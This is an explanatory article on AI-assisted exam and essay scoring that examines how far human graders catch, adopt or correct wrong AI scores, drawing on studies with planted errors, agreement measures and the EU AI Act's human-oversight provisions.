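# When AI scores mislead human graders: how errors are recognised, adopted and corrected in AI-assisted scoring

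## How people grade with an AI score in view, and the case for human review

In AI-assisted scoring, an AI system proposes a score for a piece of work, such as an exam script, an essay, a teaching video or another AI system's output, and a person decides the final score. That person, here called the grader, can accept the AI score, change it or ignore it. Graders and AI systems both make mistakes, so each can in principle catch the other's. But seeing a wrong AI score can also lead a grader to adopt it when they would otherwise have given the right one.

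In *Beyond Human Subjectivity and Error*, Gobrecht, Tuma and colleagues (2024) print a typical exam answer from their university. The question, worth 6 points, asks students to describe "the effectiveness and efficiency approaches". A model answer, used in place of a detailed rubric, defines efficiency as the ratio of output to input in monetary terms and effectiveness as how far a plan reached its targets. The student wrote that throwing water on a fire is effective because it puts the fire out, and that expensive wine would also put it out but would not be efficient. The official score was 4, presumably because the student never stated the ratio.

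Suppose now that an AI system proposes 6. This score is invented, but real AI graders make similar mistakes. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) reports that AI gave partial credit to work that human examiners had marked at zero, especially where the answer contained plausible-looking symbols, text or diagrams. For *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), independent reviewers checked the AI's evaluations of 3,851 student answers and judged 10.67% of them incorrect. Some of those evaluations were too harsh, because the AI deducted marks for valid methods that the rubric did not list.

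### Two workflows

In one common workflow, the grader scores first and sees the AI score afterwards. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had twelve experts watch twelve teaching videos and score each on ten dimensions, from 1 to 5, without AI. These are the blind scores. In a second round, the experts saw an AI score and a written rationale for every item, recorded how far they agreed with it, and could revise their own score. The score after this round is the assisted score. The researchers had replaced some of the AI scores with deliberately wrong ones, called planted errors, to see whether the experts noticed. The blind and assisted scores can be compared to see how each expert responded to each AI score. However, no group of experts took a second look without the AI, so some of the change between rounds may come from practice or from simply looking again.

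*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) used a looser version of the same workflow in ordinary exam marking. It compared human grades with those from Anthropic's coding agent on thirty-five handwritten university exam papers, and went back to the marking scheme wherever the two differed by half a mark or more on a question. Eight human grades were raised to match the AI grade, and one was kept because the AI grade was too high. Because this check covers only disagreements, it would not catch cases where the grader and the AI made the same mistake.

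In the other workflow, the AI's output is available from the start. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, asked people recruited online to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. In the assisted conditions, raters could consult an AI fact-checker while they worked. Some versions showed its verdict and confidence, while others showed only search results and quoted evidence. Because these raters never record a judgement before the AI's output is available, researchers have to compare them with people who worked unassisted. They can then estimate the AI's average effect on raters, but not its effect on one rater's judgement of one item.

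Scoring work before seeing the AI's score takes as much labour as grading without an AI, which is probably why showing the AI's score from the start appeals to anyone hoping to save time. Experiments that vary the order of these steps could test whether showing it first also makes graders more prone to anchoring, in which a number seen first influences later judgement.

### Four starting situations

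The blind score and the AI score are each right or wrong before the grader decides anything. The fire-and-wine script can serve as the example again, with 4 as the reference score (the score that counts as correct).

| Blind score | AI score | A good final decision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (right) | 4 (right) | Keep 4 |
| 4 (right) | 6 (wrong) | Keep 4 and override the AI |
| 2 (wrong) | 4 (right) | Move to 4 |
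| 2 (wrong) | 6 (wrong) | Go back to the script; neither number will do |

All of these occur in real marking, though the case where both are wrong is the hardest to document. In *Bridging Qualitative Rubrics and AI* (2026), an AI grader marked a student's definition of a periodic signal, x(t) = x(t−T), as a notational error because textbooks usually write x(t) = x(t+T). The two are equivalent, and the human grader rightly accepted the student's version. In *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the human was wrong and the AI was right. A student who was asked what mercury-203 decays into wrote Ti (titanium) instead of Tl (thallium). A teaching assistant gave full credit, probably after misreading the handwriting, while the AI gave none. A whole panel can also miss an error. One of the videos in the experiment by Dong and colleagues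 places DNA replication in the wrong phase of the cell cycle. All twelve experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct in the blind round, but the AI flagged the error.

The grader cannot tell from the scores alone which row of the table applies. The AI is two points higher whether it gives a 6 against a blind score of 4 or a 4 against a blind score of 2. The grader should keep the blind score in one case and defer to the AI in the other, but can only distinguish the two cases by looking at the script.

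Three terms follow from the table. *Recognition* means that the grader judges a wrong AI score to be wrong, whether or not they act on that judgement. *Self-correction* means replacing a wrong blind score with a better one after seeing the AI score. *Misdirection* means moving toward a wrong AI score and away from the reference score, as when the grader who had 4 ends on 5. A grader who starts at 2, sees the mistaken 6 and settles on 3 has also moved toward a wrong AI score, but has ended closer to the reference score, so this counts as self-correction even if the improvement was luck.

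*Complementary performance* means that, over many scripts, the grader and the AI together score more accurately than the better of the two alone. This is a much harder standard than beating the grader alone. In an invented example of 100 scripts, both are right on 65, only the grader on 10, only the AI on 20, and neither on 5, so the grader alone gets 75 right and the AI alone gets 85. After seeing the AI scores, the grader corrects 10 of the 20 scripts that only the AI had right, but adopts the AI's wrong score on 3 of the 10 that only the grader had right. The total is now 65 + 7 + 10 = 82, which is seven more than the grader alone but three fewer than the AI alone. To beat the AI, graders must avoid its errors on more scripts than they get wrong by keeping their own score when the AI is right, and here those numbers are 7 and 10.

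In the study by Jain and colleagues, unassisted raters averaged 75.1% accuracy and the AI reached 87.7%, so a team at 80% would have improved on the people but fallen well short of the AI. The best combination reached 91.3%, which does count as complementary, but it relied on having people rate only the sentences on which the AI's confidence was low, with the AI's evidence available but its verdict hidden.

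### Measures of error and agreement

Most studies measure how far scores are from the reference scores, because counting them only as right or wrong ignores the size of the error. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap, in points, between the scores given and the reference scores. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) squares the gaps, so that one large error counts for more than several small ones, and compares the result with chance. The calculation divides the average squared gap between the two scores for each script by the average squared gap between every reference score and every given score, regardless of script, then subtracts the result from 1. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

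Here are three imaginary scorers on four scripts:

| | Script 1 | Script 2 | Script 3 | Script 4 | MAE | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | | |
| Scorer A | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| Scorer B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Scorer C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 0 |

A and B have the same MAE because each is off by two points in total, but B has a lower QWK because its whole error is on one script. For B, the average squared gap is 4/4 = 1 and the chance figure is 4, so QWK is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. C gives everyone a 4 and has a QWK of zero, although its average error of 1.5 points might look tolerable on a long scale. As a real example, the AI that Gobrecht and colleagues trained had an MAE of 1.32 points on new questions, about 16% of the available marks. MAE also ignores direction, so a scorer who is always one point too generous has the same MAE as one who is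 randomly a point too high or too low.

Krippendorff's alpha measures how well graders agree with one another. It needs no reference score and works with any number of graders. For numerical scores, it is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared gap between graders on the same script to the average squared gap between all scores in the pool. Suppose three graders give one script 2, 2 and 3 and another 5, 5 and 6. The average squared gap is 0.67 within a script and 5.93 across the pool, so alpha is 0.89. If they instead give 3, 3, 4 and 3, 4, 4, they differ by as much on each script, but the two scripts' scores are nearly the same, so the pooled gap falls to 0.6 and alpha drops to −0.11. A low alpha can therefore result from careless graders or just from similar scripts.

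Alpha also doesn't measure accuracy. In the video experiment, it rose from 0.38 in the blind round to 0.50 once the experts had seen the AI's output. Dong and colleagues reasonably read this as evidence that the AI makes experts more consistent, but alpha would also rise if the AI pulled everyone toward the same wrong number.

### The argument for human review

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and its *Annex III* classes those "intended to be used to evaluate learning outcomes" as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) limit this to summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification, and exclude feedback meant to help students while they are learning. A grading system remains high-risk even if a teacher has the final say. The high-risk examples on the Commission's *Education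 and vocational training* page include systems that propose grades for tests and exams counting toward a final evaluation.

Providers must build such systems so that people can oversee them. Under the current text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces as amended to July 2026, overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output. They are also meant to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that this clause obliges providers to enable awareness. An overseer who is aware of the bias can still miss errors, and the article does not set a share of wrong outputs that overseers must catch. Schools and exam boards have time to think about this, since lawmakers postponed the rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules for Annex III systems will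 start to apply on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

The thought behind such rules is easy to share: if a person checks the AI's work, the mistakes will not get through. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from an association of privacy professionals, a commentator named Walter complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". One can want a human signature for other reasons, accountability for instance, whatever it does to the scores. As a claim about accuracy, though, the case for human review rests on four premises:

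1. Graders notice when an AI score is wrong.
2. When they notice, the final score comes out right.
3. When the grader has erred and the AI has not, the grader accepts the correction.
4. The gains from these corrections exceed the losses from misdirection.

Each premise can fail while the others hold, so the sections below test them separately, using evidence from graders at work. A grader can notice that 6 is too high for the fire-and-wine script without knowing whether 3, 4 or 5 is right, and a grader who started from the AI score has no blind score to fall back on. The first and third premises are also in tension, because a grader who rejects every AI score that differs from their own avoids adopting wrong scores but cannot learn from right ones. The argument needs a grader who follows the AI when that is the better choice and overrides it when it is not, which is called appropriate reliance.

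Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how gains and losses are counted. Ten corrections of one point each outnumber three misdirections of four points each, yet the average error goes up. It also depends on what the result is compared with. In the example of the 100 scripts, the gains exceeded the losses, but the AI alone would still have done better. All four premises also depend on each script having a right score, but two competent examiners might well give the fire-and-wine answer a 4 and a 5.

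## What counts as a wrong score when competent graders disagree

Competent examiners often give the same answer different scores, even when they share a detailed rubric. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, two reviewers graded the same 171 calculus answers with one rubric, and their scores matched exactly on only about 45%. The two graders in *Bridging Qualitative Rubrics and AI* had an easier task, marking electrical engineering exercises at an Australian university with a rubric of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the student had proved additivity. They still disagreed on these questions 17% of the time, and one student's proof got 1 mark out of 5 from one grader and 4 from the other. The paper examined these differences more closely and attributed 73% to interpretation and 27% to human error, such as misreading the student's work.

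An AI score can differ from a grader's without being wrong. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, faces the same problem whenever a school challenges a mark. Its *GCE Guidance on considering Marking Errors on a review or appeal* defines a marking error as a mark that "could not reasonably have been awarded" given the student's answer, the criteria and the exam board's procedures. The parallel guidance for GCSEs, *appendix 3 guidance on considering marking errors on a review or appeal*, requires the reviewer to decide whether each task has only right and wrong marks or calls for academic judgement. In Education Business, Sally Collier, then Ofqual's chief regulator, called it "a misunderstanding" to think that longer answers always have a single right mark.

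### Mistakes, outliers and differences of judgement

Some AI scores are wrong in a way that anyone who knows the subject can confirm. For one of the engineering questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to judge whether the student had calculated the coefficient c₂ = −j/4 correctly. The student had written 0.25∠−90°, which is the same number in polar form. The AI stated that the two were equivalent, then marked the answer incorrect.

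Other missed answers are harder to classify. A calculus student at UC Irvine had to sum a series and, after some untidy working, left the answer as (2²/3⁶)/(1 − 2/3), which equals the expected 4/243. The AI gave 3 out of 3, as did the teaching assistant, when its rubric accepted any sound reasoning. It gave 2 when the rubric awarded points step by step and required a simplified final answer. The student's answer is mathematically correct, but whether 2 is a wrong score depends on the rubric.

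Disagreement with most graders is weaker evidence that a score is wrong than it seems, because consensus filters out individual carelessness but not gaps in knowledge that the graders share. In the teaching-video experiment by Dong and colleagues, the AI flagged a DNA replication error that all twelve experts missed. One expert commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge the point. By the standard of consensus, the AI was wrong to flag the error.

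In other cases, both scores are defensible. Another UC Irvine student had to find the local maximum value of x/(x² + 9), which is 1/6, at x = 3. The student got the derivative wrong, found x = 3 but missed the other critical point, and never gave the maximum value. The teaching assistant gave 2 points and the AI gave 5. The teaching assistant's rubric had only a few broad score levels, while the AI's gave separate credit for differentiating, finding critical points, classifying them and reporting the maximum. The researchers consider both scores defensible under their respective rubrics. That seems fair, although the AI's comments account for only two points outside the differentiation step. Unless it added up wrongly, it gave the other three for an incorrect derivative. An examiner could reasonably object that the AI's rubric is too generous, but that would not be an objection to how the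 AI read the script.

### How researchers make reference scores

Sometimes an expert adjudicator sets the reference score after looking at all the graders' scores. Researchers may instead calculate it from those scores, using the mean, the median (the middle score) or a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest scores before averaging so that one careless grader can't shift the result much. Many studies use the official mark.

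The choice matters most when graders split into two groups. Suppose seven graders score an answer 1, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5 and 5 out of 6 because they disagree about whether it meets a key requirement. An eighth grader gives it 3 and the AI gives it 5.

| How the reference is made | Reference score | Error of the eighth grader | Error of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the seven | 3.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 3.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
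| Median | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Adjudicator who sides with the minority | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The AI's score is exactly right when judged by the median, but worse than the eighth human grader's by every other method. None of the seven graders gave the mean score, and if the requirement is all-or-nothing, perhaps none of them would defend it.

In the experiment by Dong and colleagues, the AI's measured accuracy depended on how the reference scores were set. One researcher acted as adjudicator and set each reference score after reading both the experts' blind scores and the AI's commentary. Against this reference, the AI's mean absolute error was 0.55. Against a trimmed mean of the twelve blind scores, which the AI had not influenced, it was 0.85, about the same as the median expert's 0.87. The measured benefit of showing experts the AI's output was 0.14 points against the adjudicator's reference, but only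 0.05 to 0.10 against the four references that used only blind scores.

The adjudicated reference differed from the AI score on 47% of items, so the adjudicator was not simply copying the AI. The researchers also ran their system on a GPT model instead of Google's Gemini. The two versions were about equally close to the blind experts (0.87 and 0.85), but the GPT version was almost twice as far from the adjudicated reference (1.00 against 0.55). The experts and the adjudicator had read comments from the Gemini version. Those comments probably both pointed to real faults in the videos and swayed the adjudicator to some extent.

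Discussion among graders doesn't remove every error either. In the engineering study, the two graders discussed their disagreements until they had an agreed reference. By that standard, the more experienced grader had been right on 93.8% of the yes-or-no judgements, the first-time teacher on 86.8% and the AI on 92.5%. The researchers then rechecked the AI's apparent errors and found that 7.5% of them were human errors that had survived the discussion. With 71 grading questions and ten students for each, the AI made about 710 judgements. Roughly 53 counted as wrong, but about four of those were right.

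Correcting them raises the AI's accuracy only to about 93%, though this check, too, covered only disagreements with the AI. Another 49% of the apparent AI errors were differences of interpretation. In many of these, it is debatable whether anyone was wrong, although the AI was wrong in the periodic-signal example described earlier. Clearer AI errors made up less than half of the total. Oversights such as a missed minus sign accounted for 22.7%, failures to credit valid methods that the grading questions had not anticipated for 13.2%, and rejections of equivalent forms such as the polar coefficient for 7.5%.

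Official exam marks can be wrong too. Sherwood, a critic of the reliability of school grades, cites Ofqual statistics in which only 61.2% of reviewed exam components were free of marking errors. Schools presumably request reviews of marks they find suspicious, so the error rate across all scripts may well be lower, though Sherwood suspects that the challenged scripts are more representative than people assume.

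### Agreement and accuracy

When the reference score is doubtful, greater agreement among graders is not a reliable substitute, because seeing the AI's scores can bring graders closer together whether the AI is right or wrong. Suppose the right score is 4, three graders start with 3, 4 and 5, and each moves halfway toward the AI score. If the AI gives 4, they end on 3.5, 4 and 4.5, and their average error falls from 0.67 to 0.33. If the AI gives 6, they end on 4.5, 5 and 5.5, and their average error rises to 1. In both cases the gap between the highest and lowest score halves, from 2 to 1.

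The same holds for any AI score. A grader who moves a fraction w of the way from a blind score x to an AI score a ends on (1 − w)x + wa. If two graders move by the same fraction, subtracting one assisted score from the other cancels wa and leaves the original gap multiplied by (1 − w). The increase in agreement therefore doesn't show whether the AI score was right. Agreement would be better evidence if graders moved only toward correct AI scores, but whether they do is the question under study.

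In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how far AI suggestions shift the judgements of 410 annotators recruited online. The main part of the experiment used 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about community health and vaccine decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Annotators chose which of 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism", applied to each excerpt. The task was labelling rather than scoring, but the workflow is similar because the AI proposes and a person decides. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. One group worked without AI. Other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions as a list of tags, a list identified as coming from AI, or labels already highlighted on the form.

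Majorities of annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned when they worked without suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they saw suggestions, depending on the presentation. All five annotators agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked alone and on 38% when the labels were already highlighted. The annotators seem to have kept reading, since they failed simple comprehension checks no more often with AI help than without. They felt more confident with AI help but were no faster.

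The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show about the community. Unassisted annotators found "basing decisions on data", one of the possible motives for vaccine decisions, in 4 of the 200 excerpts. Annotators who saw GPT-4's list of tags found it in 19, which moved it from the rarest motive of its kind to the joint second most common.

Schroeder and colleagues then used the labels as an answer key for GPT-4. They measured its performance with F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that are in the key with the share of the key's labels that the model found, and is 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Meta's Llama, tested the same way with its own suggestions, scored 0.44 and 0.79. The researchers evaluated the same AI labels both times and changed only the key,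 so neither model had improved.

The unassisted labels can't be treated as ground truth either. With 20 labels to consider, people can easily overlook one, and some of the 15 extra cases of "Basing decisions on data" may be correct. The experiment had no expert labels for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the shift corrected errors and how much introduced them. Schroeder and colleagues also acknowledge that crowdworkers may be easier to sway than specialists. But whichever labels are better, the rise in F1 is not evidence that GPT-4 is good at the task, because the people who made the answer key had seen GPT-4's answers. A university would make the same mistake if it had teachers review AI scores and then cited how closely the final scores matched the AI's as evidence that the AI scores well.

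### The errors of AI scorers in 2026

A fairer test compares AI scores with marks that people gave independently. For OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a Cambridge-led team compared the official marks of 761 undergraduate psychology essays from three English universities with marks from three AI models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The team tried 27 prompts per model on a fifth of the essays, chose the best, and combined the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

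| University | Same degree band as the human mark | Average gap, on a 100-point scale | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

The Cambridge QWK is close to what OpRaise would expect between two human markers, but the other two are lower, so a good result at one university is weak evidence of how well scoring will work at another. Some of the gap probably reflects defensible differences in judgement. In the University of Cambridge's account of the project, the psychologist Deborah Talmi says her subject values critical judgement "over single correct answers", which is partly why the team chose it.

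All three models gave marks closer to the middle of the range than human examiners did. On average, the AI marked essays several points lower when examiners had given them 75, and several points higher when examiners had given them 50. Part of this would happen with any second marker, because an essay with a very high mark is more likely than most to have had a generous examiner. Stronger evidence is that the spread of the AI marks was between 0.47 and 0.82 of the human spread, depending on the model and university.

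Even here we should expect some narrowing, because random differences between examiners add to the spread of human marks. If two examiners' marks correlated at 0.6, a flawless marker's standard deviation would be about 0.77 of theirs. The upper end of OpRaise's range could therefore fit accurate marking, but a ratio of 0.47 would require examiners who hardly agreed. The pull towards the middle persisted even under the best prompts, although some of them gave the models the expected distribution of marks and told them to counteract the bias. It does the most harm near the boundaries for a First and for a pass, where a few points can change a student's degree.

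The AI marks also rose with an essay's length, range of vocabulary, sentence complexity and use of linking words. These effects were mostly small, but the human marks were almost unrelated to these features. A long, fluent essay with little content may therefore get a higher mark from an AI than from an examiner.

A second AI is not much of a safeguard against such errors, because two AI systems that give the same score may share a bias. The three models agreed with one another far more than with the examiners, and the intraclass correlation (a measure of consistency between raters) among the models was 0.91. Schroeder and colleagues found something similar with older models, where Llama's labels matched GPT-4's better than either matched the unassisted annotators'.

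*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 65 studies published up to August 2025. Most measures of agreement fell between 0.30 and 0.80, though QWK ranged from −0.10 to 0.97. Prompts made a large difference. In one study, adding example essays raised ChatGPT's QWK from 0.14 to 0.53. The review gives no overall average because the studies reported their results too differently. Most studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, and 55 of the 65 concerned language learning, so the review is a poor guide to how current models mark subject knowledge. Still, OpRaise's figures with much newer models fall in the same range. Essay marking may have improved more slowly than the models overall, or disagreement among human markers may limit how closely even better models can match them.

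AI scores are too generous in some studies and too harsh in others. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reports research in which AI tools typically gave higher marks than people did. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) found that openly available models typically gave lower marks than people did, especially for grammar and conventions. When their best model rated separate traits in essays by English learners, its scores were an average of 0.66 points too low on a five-point scale. It was almost unbiased when it used a full rubric to give a different set of essays a single overall score.

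The same system can be too harsh on some answers and too lenient on others. The UC Irvine AI averaged 0.40 points below the teaching assistants, partly because the assistants were lenient. But it was too generous to explanations that followed the expected steps with faulty reasoning. A grader who routinely adds a point to make up for a harsh AI will therefore make some scores worse. A department could instead estimate the bias from essays that its own staff have marked without AI. Kucia and colleagues found that a very small sample was often enough to detect a consistent bias on traits such as grammar, while content and organisation typically needed much larger samples.

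## Recognising a wrong AI score: an experiment with planted errors

The first premise of the case for human review is that graders notice when an AI score is wrong. To test this, researchers need scores that are wrong beyond reasonable dispute. An AI's own mistakes are often open to dispute among competent graders, so Dong and colleagues planted errors of their own in the teaching-video experiment.

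The twelve videos covered circular motion, cell division, the centres of triangles, and overfitting in machine learning, with three on each topic. The twelve experts came from universities in Taiwan and had at least an undergraduate degree and some teaching experience. The ten dimensions included factual accuracy, visual design and pacing. The experts scored with a particular learner in mind. For one video on cell division, the learner was a seventh-grader with a fifteen-minute attention span who knew roughly that cells split but lacked the vocabulary for chromosomes.

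On 34 of the 120 items (twelve videos times ten dimensions), the researchers replaced the AI's score with one at least two points higher or lower. They excluded eight of these from the analysis, either because the experts had no clear consensus or because finding the error took knowledge the video did not supply. Of the remaining 26 errors, 9 were too generous and 17 too harsh. For comparison, the researchers used 80 items on which the AI's own score was within a point of the reference score, which counted as correct. Every expert judged every item, giving 312 judgements of planted errors and 960 of correct scores.

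The experts were told to "verify, don't copy", because the assistant could be wrong, but they didn't know that anyone had tampered with the scores. The researchers counted an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 as an objection.

### Catch rates and AUC

The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores, so more than half of the errors passed without objection. Their average agreement was 2.73 for planted errors and 3.85 for correct scores, so their typical response to an error was closer to doubt than to firm rejection.

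Dong and colleagues put more weight on another figure, an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.77. The curve shows how the share of errors caught and the share of false alarms both rise as graders become readier to object. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong AI score got a lower agreement rating than a randomly chosen correct one. If the two ratings are equal, a coin toss decides which counts as lower, as in the definition in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019). An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every wrong score got a lower rating than every correct one.

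Ties matter here because a five-point scale produces many of them. Suppose an expert gives four wrong scores agreement ratings of 1, 2, 4 and 4, and four correct scores ratings of 3, 4, 4 and 5. Of the sixteen possible pairs of a wrong and a correct score, the wrong score has the lower rating in ten, the same rating in four and the higher rating in two. Each tie counts as half, so AUC is 12/16, or 0.75, although the wrong score has the lower rating in only 62.5% of the pairs. The paper's interpretation of 0.77, that a planted error gets the lower rating 77% of the time, is therefore a little too strong.

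The experts caught only 44% of the wrong scores, but their AUC was 0.77 because it also reflects finer distinctions, such as giving a wrong score a 3 and a correct one a 4. If they had been able to answer only yes or no, with the same 44% catch rate and 10% false-alarm rate, their AUC would have been (0.44 + 0.90)/2 = 0.67. An expert who gives a 3 may well have doubts, but a colleague looking for objections wouldn't find one.

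Signal detection theory separately measures how well people distinguish two kinds of case and how readily they flag one of them. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses it to analyse how people respond to AI advice, and it also suits the video experiment. In its standard form, the theory treats agreement with wrong scores and agreement with correct scores as two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The experts objected to 44% of the wrong scores and 10% of the correct ones, which puts the centres of the curves about 1.1 standard deviations apart. That implies an AUC of 0.79, close to the observed value. On this model, the experts could have caught 70% of the planted errors just by objecting more readily, but they would also have objected to about 27% of the correct scores.

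These rates apply to errors that an expert could check against the video. The researchers deliberately excluded planted errors that a grader could recognise only by knowing the subject. For example, all twelve experts missed a DNA replication error in the blind round. If the AI had missed it too, an expert who didn't know the biology would have had no basis for objecting. The 44% is therefore probably too optimistic for a mixed set of errors that includes some outside the grader's knowledge.

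The rationales could have made the errors easier or harder to catch. A very positive comment next to a score of 1 would reveal the error, while a comment rewritten to justify the 1 might hide it. The paper mentions only replacing the scores, though the planted items looked like the others on screen.

### Large and small errors

The experts caught 29% of planted errors that were two points away from the AI's original score, 41% of those three points away and 55% of those four points away. They missed 45% of even the largest possible errors, where the AI's 5 had been changed to a 1 or its 1 to a 5.

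Some of the rise from 29% to 55% may be due to easier cases rather than larger errors. A four-point error is possible only where the AI originally gave the top or bottom score, and very good or very bad work is probably the easiest to judge.

Large errors also distort scores more when experts miss them. Multiplying the size of each error by the share that experts missed gives an average of 1.4 unchallenged points per two-point error and 1.8 per three-point or four-point error. Experts caught four-point errors more often than three-point errors, but only by enough to offset the extra point.

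The experiment included no planted one-point errors, though small errors are the most common in practice. The AI's own scores were within a point of the adjudicated reference on 92% of items. If detection keeps falling as errors get smaller, experts would catch well under 29% of one-point errors. Some of the 80 "correct" scores were also up to a point off, so some objections counted as false alarms may have been justified.

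The planted errors differed from the AI's natural errors in direction as well as size. The AI's original scores were too high by an average of 0.37 points, and by 0.67 on the three dimensions that depend on what the video shows, such as visual design. About two thirds of the planted scores were too low. The experts caught 51% of the planted scores that were too high and 40% of those that were too low, but only nine were too high, so a few easy items could account for the difference.

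Evidence from other fields suggests that graders won't always become suspicious when an AI score is far from their own. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, asked 157 British GPs to estimate the risk of colorectal cancer for hypothetical patients. The GPs then saw the estimate of an established risk calculator and could revise their own. On average, they moved a little over halfway toward the calculator's estimate. The further apart the two estimates were, the further the GPs moved, by about 0.67 percentage points for each extra point of distance, and this increase slowed only slightly at large distances.

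That was probably sensible, since the calculator was validated and a large gap may well have meant that the GP had misjudged the risk. The study had no planted errors, so we can't tell whether the GPs would have resisted an absurd estimate. Other experiments on advice have produced mixed results about distance. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one in which people gave distant advice less weight, one in which they gave it more, and one in which distance made no difference. A large gap is evidence of an error, but people can attribute that error to the AI or to themselves.

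The gaps in the video experiment are distances from the AI's original score, while a grader reacts to the distance from their own score. If an expert's blind score was 2 and the AI had originally given 5, a planted 1 would be four points from the AI's original score but only one point from the expert's. Objecting to the planted score would then mean questioning their own score too. Such cases may have been fairly common, because the experts disagreed with one another a good deal in the blind round.

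### Results on the unaltered scores

On the 86 items without planted errors, the experts' mean absolute error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 after they saw the AI's output, and Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.38 to 0.50. Eight of the twelve experts became more accurate, and none became clearly less accurate. The gain in accuracy stays between 0.13 and 0.16 points when any one video is omitted, so no single video accounts for it.

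Some of the gain may come from faults the experts had overlooked, like the misplaced DNA replication. Dong and colleagues found 16 items on which the reference score differed from the experts' blind average by at least 0.8 points in the direction of the AI's assessment. They treat 16 as an upper limit on such faults, because some of these items may reflect ordinary differences of opinion. An item would also be counted as an overlooked fault if a mistaken AI comment had persuaded the adjudicator.

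The same problem affects any comparison between the experts and the AI. Measured against the adjudicated scores, the AI's error was 0.55 and the assisted experts' was 0.73, so the experts would have been more accurate if they had copied the AI. The assisted experts did better when the reference was the trimmed mean of the experts' blind scores, with an error of 0.68 compared with 0.85 for the AI. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the AI's comments may have influenced the adjudicated scores, the experts' own scores went into the trimmed mean, and the AI's figures cover all 120 items rather than 86. As the previous section explained, the gain from assistance is also smaller when the reference uses blind scores alone.

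The recognition results depend much less on how the reference score is set, with an AUC of 0.77 or 0.78 for all five methods. This is to be expected, since the planted errors are at least two points from the AI's original score and the doubtful ones were left out.

### Objecting without revising

The experts revised their own score 21% of the time after seeing a planted error and 17% of the time after seeing a correct AI score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad AI score without changing their own.

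An expert whose blind score was right should object to a planted error and keep that score. Revising the blind score would help only if it was also wrong. The low revision rate after planted errors could therefore be a sign of good judgement rather than a failure to act. To find out, we need to know how many revisions moved the score further from the correct one.

The paper reports a misdirection rate of 17% and a "constructive-adoption rate" of 16%, which presumably counts revisions toward a correct AI score. The 17% is a share of the *revised* scores on items with planted errors, while the 16% is a share of *all* scores on items where the AI was correct. The similar percentages therefore don't show that the experts were about as likely to follow the AI into an error as out of one. The table puts both rates on the same basis.

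| | After a planted error | After a correct AI score |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | 312 | 960 |
| Revised scores | about 66 | about 163 |
| Revisions that followed the AI | about 11 (misdirection) | about 154 (constructive adoption) |
| As a share of revised scores | 17% | 94% |
| As a share of all scores | about 4% | 16% |

Whichever basis we choose, the experts followed correct AI scores much more often than wrong ones, by about four to one when we count all scores. These counts may be off by a few because they come from rounded percentages. They also depend on the paper's account of its own denominators. If the 17% were a share of all 312 scores, about 53 of the 66 revisions would have been misdirected, and the experts would look much more gullible. The researchers have released the individual ratings, so others can check.

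If the paper's account is accurate, recognising the planted errors was not the experts' main protection against them. The experts let about 175 of the 312 errors pass without objection, but at most about 11 of those cases, or 6%, can have ended in misdirection. Some of these experts may have given a blind score close to the planted one and seen nothing to change. Others rated the AI score as acceptable, or at least not objectionable, but kept a different score of their own. They could do this because they already had a blind score. Without one, a wrong AI score that a grader fails to recognise may become the final score.

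When graders keep their first score, they also keep any mistake in it. An average blind error of 0.87 points suggests that about half of the blind scores were at least a point off. The experts improved only about 16% of their scores on items where the AI was correct, so they probably left most of their own errors in place.

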